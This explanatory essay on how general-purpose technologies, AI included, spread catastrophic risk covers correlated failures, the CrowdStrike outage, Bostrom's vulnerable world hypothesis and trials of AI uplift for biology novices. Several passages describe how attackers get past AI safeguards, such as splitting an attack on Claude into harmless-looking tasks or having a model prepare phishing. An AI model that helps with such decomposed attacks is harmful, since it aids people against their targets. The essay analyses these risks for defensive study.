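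Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine does. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that if industry had built its products around bromine compounds instead, severe ozone loss could have appeared everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it. The actual harm was slow because of chlorine's properties, which nobody had considered when choosing a refrigerant.

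Leaded petrol shows that time, few producers and available substitutes may not be enough to prevent global harm. Only a few companies ever made the lead additive, and engineers knew in the 1920s that alcohol also prevented engine knocking. Doctors warned of lead poisoning at a government conference in Washington in 1925. American refiners began to sell unleaded petrol widely only in the 1970s, largely because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet new pollution rules. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. Researchers published strong evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer in 1950, and more than a billion people still use tobacco.

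## How being general-purpose changes the harm a technology can do

CFCs did global harm because everyone lives under the same ozone layer. A general-purpose technology can also spread harm through a shared component, since hospitals, airlines and banks may all rely on it and stop working when it fails. People can combine the technology's abilities in ways its maker never considered. Over several decades, it can also make armies far more powerful.

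### Failing together

The earlier calculation for product-related deaths assumed that one person's death had no bearing on anyone else's. To see what happens when that is false, let N be the number of units in use, p the chance that any one of them fails in a year, and r the correlation between the failures of any two. If r is 0, one unit's failure is no guide to whether another will fail. If r is 1, they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np in either case, but the variance is

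Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent units. The bracket accounts for the effect of pairs. Each unit forms a pair with N − 1 others, and every pair that tends to fail together makes the yearly total vary more.

If a million units each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, an average of 1,000 fail each year, whatever the correlation (r) between failures. If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every year has between 900 and 1,100 failures. If r is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. A correlation of 0.01 means that when one unit fails, the chance that a given other unit also fails rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. The standard deviation grows so much because a million units form about half a trillion pairs, and each pair adds a little to the variance.

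The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation three times the average implies many quiet years and a few very bad ones. There might be no failures in ten years out of eleven and about 11,000 in the other. Or there might be about 990 failures in every year except one in 100,000, when all million units fail. Both patterns average about 1,000 failures a year and have a correlation of about 0.01, so even a correct estimate of r is not enough to determine the worst case. In the second pattern, as with technology B, a century of records would probably not include the year when every unit fails.

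Adding more units does not remove this variation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for the average behaviour of many AI traders, in which part of the variance shrinks as the number of traders grows but the part due to correlation does not. In the example above, the standard deviation stays at about three times the average whether there are ten thousand units or a billion.

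### The CrowdStrike outage

A shared flaw makes units fail at the same time only if they also share a trigger, such as a power cut or a software update that reaches every machine within minutes. Takata's airbag inflators shared a flaw, but each burst only when its own car crashed.

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out an update that both introduced a flaw and triggered it. Its Falcon software watches computers for signs of attack, and the company often sends it new detection rules. The Hacker News (2024) traces the resulting crashes mainly to a new type of rule that had 21 input fields, when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When a rule used the 21st, the software tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. Many machines then crashed again each time they restarted.

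Microsoft estimated that the outage affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. The disruption was much larger than that share suggests because many of the machines belonged to hospitals, airlines and other large organisations. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, directly lost $5.4 billion.

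CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines stuck in a restart loop often could not download the corrected version, so technicians had to repair many by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of the Windows machines running its software were back online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July, with the remaining gap within normal weekly variation. The company also added a check to stop the software reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside firms to review its code, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024).

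Ten days is very fast compared with the Takata recalls, which are still going on after eighteen years. More than 99 per cent of Windows machines were unaffected, mostly because they did not run Falcon. But the recovery was quick partly because the faulty file did no lasting damage. By contrast, the NotPetya malware, which spread in 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, left data on many computers unrecoverable.

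### Many applications, one AI model

General-purpose AI creates a similar dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models underpin applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault could appear in all of them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent, but adds that each company maintains several families of models that fail in different ways.

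Experiments have begun to measure how closely such failures coincide. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports results from 18,000 tasks, scored by fixed rules, in which one AI agent handed its work to a second. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one failed. The correlation between their failures, the r of the formula, was 0.916. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association, but choosing one from another company did not significantly reduce it further. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and its main result comes from one fairly small model.

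The correlation of 0.916 between the two agents' failures is too high to use in the formula for a million users. The agents were working on the same task, whereas a million people ask for different things at different times, and the correlation between the failures they encounter is normally much lower. It would rise if something affected all the users at once, such as a faulty model update.

Different models also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies.

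Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent, though some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job. In a version where each employer could hire only one person, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better on average when all employers shared a single model, because the top-ranked applicants received more offers.

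Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement comes from similarity between models, since two models may fail on the same question because it is hard. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement in the same data disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If nearly every model has the same blind spot, this method will treat the questions in it as hard, so they could not tell whether difficulty or a shared blind spot caused the failures. The number of simultaneous failures is the same either way, but the remedy differs because a second model doesn't help with a task that is too hard for both.

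Similar behaviour can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single asset, with AI traders alongside others who traded at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as their share of the market grew. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the reported value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told them to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were AI, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and because they misled all the AI traders together, the experiment does not show how often that would happen in a real market.

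### What backups and variety can do

The usual protection against failure is a backup. If a main system and its backup each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If the failures have a correlation of 0.01, both fail about 11 times in a million, which is still much better than having no backup. At a correlation of 0.9, both fail about 900 times in a million, so the backup is almost useless.

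A backup therefore has to differ from the main system in whatever causes the failure. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that an insurer may gain nothing by switching suppliers if both suppliers use the same underlying model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting companies or model families can overstate how varied a system is.

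Shared training data can also cause shared failures. Suppose a group of well-qualified job applicants makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, and several employers train their models on the same sample of 1,000 people. The chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is about 37 per cent (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). The models would then have no evidence about the group, and all of them may reject its members. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that only more independent data will help in cases like this. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1 per cent would take a sample of about 4,600 people. But when errors come from random choices during training, training several models on the same data can be enough to make them fail on different people.

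Software engineers have long tried to get this kind of variety by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, independently written programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the idea with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. On average, the majority vote of three programs was more reliable than a single program. Variety can therefore reduce the risk even when the versions are not fully independent.

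### Uses the maker cannot foresee

The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot test most of the things people might do with it, because its abilities can be combined in too many ways. A toaster maker can test for most of what an owner might do, including reaching inside with a fork. If a model had 100 separate abilities and each harmful use required four of them, the developer could test every ability individually but would face about 3.9 million combinations.

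In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use phishing as their example. An attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving up a password has an AI model scan social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, and write each of them a friendly message. Later he uses the stolen passwords to get into their accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is clearly true of the early steps, which a marketing department might also request, but it is hard to accept for breaking into accounts. Their main point still holds. A request for a persuasive email may contain nothing to show whether the sender is selling software or stealing passwords, because the plan that connects the steps is in the attacker's own code.

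Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, partly by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases, and Anthropic banned their accounts once it had identified them. A company that sees all the requests from one account can sometimes recognise that together they form an attack, but an attacker could make this harder by spreading the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

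People can also stop the harm after a model has produced its output. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main controls where people buy and screen materials. These defences only have to detect the harmful result, so they can work against a combination that the model's developer never thought of.

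Unforeseen uses of a technology do not necessarily cause large-scale harm. Phishing, for example, can cost a company a lot of money, but it usually harms one organisation at a time. A wider range of possible misuses makes a catastrophe more likely only if some combination of the technology's abilities could cause one.

### Electricity and war

Electricity has a much longer record of unexpected uses, many of them military. Ding and Dafoe (*Engines of Power*, 2021) studied how it changed warfare from the mid-nineteenth century to the Second World War. Many people at the time expected an electric super-weapon. In 1911 *Technical World* magazine predicted that by 1950 armies would use waves of electricity to destroy everything across hundreds of miles. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that would bring peace by killing whole armies at the flip of a switch.

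Electricity changed war through many smaller improvements, but no such weapon appeared. French troops used searchlights to reveal the Prussian forces besieging Paris in the war of 1870–71. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from a central position. Radio let commanders coordinate distant ships and let the British listen to German messages and track submarines. Even experts failed to foresee some of this. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 inventions, declared in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

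Electricity's indirect effect came through factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the installed power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by its end. Ding and Dafoe attribute such increases to cheap electricity. Wartime demand is a more obvious cause, although factories without electric motors might not have been able to meet it. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that some economic historians question how much electrification raised productivity.

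Electricity took decades to change warfare. The first practical dynamos date from the 1870s, but most armed forces did not use electrical equipment widely until the First World War or later. Radar became important only in the Second World War, although it relied on a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz had discovered in 1888. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread faster. The first modern one entered service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913. Nuclear fission, which also had few military uses, went from discovery to use in war even faster. Chemists discovered it in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945.

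The military use of electricity also favoured countries that already had strong electrical industries. Before the First World War, Russia's submarines were close to British standards, but its army was short of telephones, radio equipment and people who knew how to encrypt messages. German commanders could read detailed Russian orders before the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where they captured about 100,000 men. In this case a general-purpose technology increased the power of industrial states rather than giving small groups the means to kill on a large scale.

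This history is weak evidence that electricity raised catastrophic risk. Ding and Dafoe studied how effective armies became and did not estimate how many people died. A more effective army may kill more people, but it may also deter an attack or end a war sooner. Some of electricity's most important military uses, such as searchlights and radar, were largely defensive. Electricity caused no catastrophe by itself. Militaries used it in both world wars, but nobody can say how many of the deaths would have occurred without it.

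Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, though they also warn against generalising from one case. AI models have improved very quickly since they wrote that in 2021, but their argument concerns how long armies take to reorganise around a technology, which can be a long time even when the technology improves fast.

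### Does generality create the danger?

In each of these cases, the harm came through something specific, such as a security program, a phishing email or a naval gun. Falcon, the security program, is not a general-purpose technology, but it could disrupt both hospitals and airlines because it ran on computers, which are general-purpose. One could conclude that generality only spreads dangers, and that regulators should concentrate on the dangerous applications.

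That conclusion leaves out what happens when many sectors fail at once. When one industry breaks down, a society can usually rely on others to limit the damage. A hospital that loses mains power can switch to a diesel generator, but a long enough blackout also stops the pumps at the fuel depot and the phones staff would use to order more fuel. The hospital then loses its backup as well as its mains power. That extra harm would not occur if only hospitals used electricity, so generality creates some of the danger here.

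Generality explains less about the harm from weapons and deliberate misuse. The Manhattan Project needed huge amounts of electricity to enrich uranium, and chose Oak Ridge in Tennessee partly for its power supply. But the project also depended on steel, railways and telephones. Every industrial country had electricity and most did not build a bomb, so electricity is a poor explanation of where the danger came from. Controls on uranium and enrichment equipment are useful because few other activities need either, while a limit on electricity would have harmed everyone.

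How well this reasoning applies to a newer technology depends on how much work it takes to turn the general capability into a dangerous one. Going from electricity to the atomic bomb took a scientific discovery, rare materials and tens of thousands of workers. If an AI model or a standard set of laboratory tools could provide most of a dangerous capability with little further invention, the general technology would itself be a large part of the danger, and controlling only the final application might come too late.

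## How destructive capability reaches more people

Only a government could supply the materials and labour needed to build the first atomic bombs. This limit came from the physics of uranium and plutonium rather than from anyone's choice, and scientists learned of it only by investigating. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if the bomb had been easy to make.

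Bostrom's thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from a real event, the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In the fictional version, Szilard also realises that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He cannot warn other physicists without spreading the secret. The American government could close every physics department, but students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would destroy many cities. In his optimistic ending, the survivors give up glass and electricity and live under strict surveillance.

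### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are moderately harmful ones or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, since they turned out to be hard to make.

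The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Devastation here means any event at least as destructive as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of the population, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. The threshold is well short of extinction but higher than those other writers use for a global catastrophe, such as 10 million deaths or a tenth of humanity. Bostrom chose it to identify disasters that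 would be bad enough to justify drastic political change.

Bostrom uses the term "semi-anarchic default condition" for the way the world works now. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every serious crime before it happens, and no authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments also have many different motives, so there are always a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

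Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what the paper calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. Whether a technology qualifies depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions in that time, one successful group would be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

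In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful states have strong reasons to do something enormously destructive. During the Cold War, both superpowers kept nuclear missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. Bostrom considers what could have happened if submarines had been easy to track. The side that fired first might have escaped retaliation, and each side would have had to fear that the other was about to fire.

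A Type-2b vulnerability comes from many small harms that add up. Bostrom's example is a hypothetical world where the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, so ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing warm the planet by 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3 °C.

Type-0 covers accidents with a technology whose danger nobody has noticed. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but Bostrom points out that such calculations can be wrong. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to the explosion.

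Only Type-1 requires individuals to gain the power of mass destruction. Type-2b can arise from a product that doesn't look dangerous. Bostrom suggests that CFCs could have been an example if industry had used far more of them and their effect on the climate had been severe but delayed. A consumer product could therefore be a black ball. Generality matters most for Type-1, because a technology with many legitimate uses gives many people knowledge and equipment, and governments cannot withdraw it without giving up those uses.

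### Estimating the risk from many actors

The physician John Sotos put this concern into a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), which aims to estimate how long a technological civilisation survives, on Earth or elsewhere. In the model, E is the number of actors (people, groups or states) who have the means to end civilisation, and P is the probability that each does so in a given year. The model assumes that the actors behave independently and that the first use ends civilisation.

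Each actor refrains for a year with probability 1 − P, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − P) multiplied by itself E times. The risk in one year is therefore

1 − (1 − P)^E

With a million actors and a P of one in ten million, this comes to about 9.5 per cent, and the average wait for a catastrophe is roughly ten years. When P is small, the hazard rate is almost exactly E × P, so increasing the number of actors tenfold has the same effect as increasing each actor's probability tenfold. The table gives results for several pairs of E and P.

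| Actors (E) | Yearly probability for each (P) | Risk in one year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 56 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | 10 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

Both inputs are guesses. For E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The papers listed about 1.56 million different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He used these numbers to suggest how many people might be able to exploit some future discovery in genetics, but he accepts that far fewer were engineering organisms. He also defines an actor as someone who can both obtain such a weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. By that definition, he put the number at the time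 at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

Sotos has even less evidence for P, because nobody has data on how often people with the power to end civilisation use it. He therefore tries various values, including one in ten million and one in a billion. The average wait is 100 times longer with the second value than with the first.

The formula also treats P as known, which can greatly change the result. Suppose there are a million actors, and P is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. The chance of surviving a century is almost zero in the first case and about 90 per cent in the second, so overall it is about 45 per cent. Putting the average of the two values into the formula gives only 0.6 per cent. Sotos argues that a spread of values around the same average would make survival less likely. That is correct if some people are more dangerous than others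 and the average is known, but uncertainty about the average raises the estimated chance of survival.

He also ignores near misses. A failed attack would probably lead governments to restrict access, so E and P might fall before anyone succeeded. But if E grows, survival time gets shorter. In his example, the median falls from 600 years to about 190 if the number of actors grows by 1 per cent a year.

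Sotos suggests that the short lifetimes of civilisations could explain why astronomers have found no sign of others. The lack of signs has many other possible explanations, including that intelligent life rarely evolves, so it is very weak evidence for the model. Nielsen (2023) opens his notes on the vulnerable world hypothesis with a 1978 passage in which Carl Sagan calls such despair "quite premature".

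The model is more useful for working out how rare misuse would have to be. Sotos imagines hospital staff routinely writing genetic programs for individual cancer patients and packaging the programs in viruses. Perhaps a million people worldwide would then engineer viruses at work. If each of them had the means to end civilisation, keeping the risk below 1 per cent over ten years would require a P below one in a billion. He doubts that human nature allows so low a figure. He expects biotechnology to spread in a way that nuclear weapons have not, because nearly everyone would want a treatment like this.

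### Is intent too rare to matter?

Most violent people want something, such as money, revenge or political power, that they could not enjoy in a devastated world. Bostrom names two possible exceptions, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. Two groups in several decades is not many, and neither devastated civilisation.

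He replies that the world's population is so large that thousands of people share even very rare motives. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would carry out mass destruction given the means and could not be deterred. This rate is another guess. If it is right, then among a million people with the means, about one on average would also have the motive.

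That calculation assumes that motive is as common among people with the means as among everyone else. Scientists with years of training might be less likely to want to cause mass destruction, and their colleagues might notice if they did. But someone could also acquire the skill in order to do so. Sotos points out that P is 1 for such a person, and that even one reduces civilisation's expected survival time in the model to zero.

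Bostrom also estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only about 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating civilisation with a new technology would take one attacker or thousands. If one is enough, reducing the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 makes almost no difference. This reasoning is convincing for a technology that lets one person kill billions, but it assumes that such a technology might exist. For a weapon that kills a few thousand people at a time, half as many attackers would mean roughly half as many deaths.

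Sotos includes accidents in P, along with mental illness, incompetence and bad design. An honest researcher whose laboratory leaks a dangerous organism would count. The rarity of murderous motives does not protect against such accidents, although better laboratory safety might.

### Skill and materials

Knowing how to do something is often very different from being able to do it, as Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, pointed out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Making a virus takes more than introducing genetic material into cells. When a delicate experiment fails, someone has to work out why and correct it. Researchers call this skill tacit knowledge, and the article says nobody can learn it from a textbook alone.

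Materials can also be a barrier, as uranium is for nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks restricting them is a good defence against many threats, but it fails when the ingredients are already everywhere, as in his "easy nukes" scenario, or when too many industries need them. Biotechnology may be an intermediate case. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, instead of each laboratory owning a machine to make it. He also expects that a new technology may be hard to use at first. Perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories could misuse it for several years, during which employers could screen them and governments could prepare other defences.

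AI is one reason it is uncertain how long the skill barrier will last. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such models help novices with biology tasks on a computer. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, the novices with AI beat the experts. The models often scored even higher on their own, so the novices were not using their full capability.

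### The laboratory trial

These results came from tasks done on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI also helps beginners in a laboratory. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled the stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models, with some of the models' safety systems switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

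Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, but this difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

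Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. The result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

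The models' errors may explain part of the gap between the computer tests and the laboratory. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". An expert might have spotted mistakes that a beginner often could not. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory techniques are easier to learn by watching.

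The low success rates surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was a success rate of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, at 30 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They only slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak.

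The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks, and developers have since released more capable models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by one of the researchers, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

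### Experts and developers' thresholds

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Someone with laboratory training has less to learn and is better able to recognise bad advice, so AI might bring a trained person to a dangerous level of ability well before a beginner. In its note, GovAI calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though it expects these to be harder to run.

AI companies have done some of this testing through written tasks and published the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote virology plans. Those with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but even the best plans were not fully workable. OpenAI reported in a 2026 card that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8 per cent on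 a test about laboratory protocols, below the experts' 54 per cent.

Developers set ability thresholds at which they add stronger safeguards. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This precaution is compatible with the trial, which found no significant effect. A company that waited for a trial to find a large effect would already have released the model that caused it. For this reason, GovAI's note recommends that companies have safeguards ready beforehand.

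Specialised AI models matter as well as general chatbots. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. This work still requires skilled people and a laboratory. It could expand what experts can make even if the number of people who can make something dangerous hardly changed.

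### Could defences arrive first?

A new weapon matters less if people already have an effective defence against it. In Sotos's model, a complete defence reduces E to zero, because nobody would then have the means to end civilisation. Bostrom also accepts that a vulnerability can be temporary. He recommends "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks.

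Sotos doubts that defences would stay ahead in biology. An attacker could choose among many possible organisms, and each might need its own remedy. Unless people were already vaccinated, doctors would have to detect the outbreak and identify its cause. Companies would then have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a treatment, perhaps in billions of doses, before the disease had spread too far. But Sotos writes as though every attack would work. Attackers also have to develop and test their weapons, usually in secret and with far less money than a government.

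Some of that money is now going into prevention. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cites a warning from the research organisation RAND that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to try to develop a weapon. RAND recommends several layers, including limits on access, screening of materials, and systems that detect misuse, so that an attacker would have to get past all of them.

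Bostrom thinks that partial measures like these are worth having but would not be enough against every black ball. He argues that to be safe from Type-1 technologies in general, states would need to be able to intercept almost anyone who began to prepare an attack. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. He acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic government stay in power, and he does not conclude that the world should build it. But he argues for at least developing the capability early, because a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond.

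The case for such a surveillance system depends heavily on how likely a black ball is, which the paper does not estimate. A surveillance state could itself do lasting harm on a very large scale, and the world would face that risk even if the urn contained no black ball.

### Can anyone test the hypothesis?

The hypothesis predicts that dangerous capabilities will appear "at some point", so no number of safe inventions could refute it. It sets no time limit for "extremely likely" either. A constant annual risk, however small, makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, so on a loose enough reading almost any lasting risk would make the hypothesis true. It is also unclear how much the world would have to change to have "sufficiently" left the semi-anarchic condition. If governments expanded surveillance and no disaster followed, supporters could credit the surveillance, and critics could reply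 that there had never been a black ball.

A defender of the hypothesis can answer that claims that are hard to refute are often reasonable. For example, it is hard to refute the claim that an undiscovered fault lies under a city, but that claim may still be a good reason to build carefully. Bostrom presents the hypothesis mainly as a way to organise thinking about risk. This is a fair defence of the concept, but it gives little support to any particular estimate of the danger.

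No invention has yet devastated civilisation by Bostrom's definition, which is some evidence that black balls have been rare among past inventions. It would be poor evidence if every black ball killed everyone, since nobody would be left to record it, but a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. The record is less informative about technologies unlike any that came before.

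Claims about a particular technology are easier to test. Researchers can measure how many people can use it, how much skill and equipment they need, and whether a new tool changes those requirements. Hong and colleagues did this for one group of beginners and one generation of AI models, and others could repeat the trial as the models improve.

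## The argument that compounding advances raise the risk each year

In Bostrom's urn, each invention is a separate ball. But inventions also help people make further inventions, and this suggests a broader argument, on which the danger grows every year even if no single technology is a black ball:

1. Advances build on one another, so technological capability grows faster than linearly, meaning that each year adds more than the year before.
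2. The power to destroy grows along with capability in general.
3. Safeguards grow more slowly than the power to destroy.
4. The hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe in a given year, therefore keeps rising.

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year and climbs smoothly, doubling every 20 years. The cumulative risk over a century is then

0.001 × (20 / ln 2) × (2⁵ − 1) ≈ 0.89

where ln 2 is about 0.693, and 2⁵ appears because a century contains five doublings. The chance of survival is exp(−0.89), or about 41 per cent. If the rate never rose, it would be about 90 per cent.

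| After | Hazard rate, if it doubles | Survival, if it doubles | Survival, if it stays at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.2% a year | 97% | 98% |
| 40 years | 0.4% a year | 92% | 96% |
| 60 years | 0.8% a year | 82% | 94% |
| 80 years | 1.6% a year | 65% | 92% |
| 100 years | 3.2% a year | 41% | 90% |

Just over half of the cumulative risk comes in the last 20 years, so the total depends heavily on how long the doubling lasts. If the doubling stopped after 40 years and the rate stayed at 0.4 per cent from then on, the chance of surviving the century would be about 72 per cent.

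The risk could rise each year even without faster-than-linear growth. In a simple model, the hazard rate equals destructive power divided by the strength of the safeguards, so even slow, linear growth in destructive power would raise the risk if safeguards did not improve. If destructive power doubles every 10 years and safeguards double every 20, the hazard rate doubles every 20 years. If both double every 10 years, it stays the same. Compounding mainly affects how quickly the risk could rise.

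### How far advances compound

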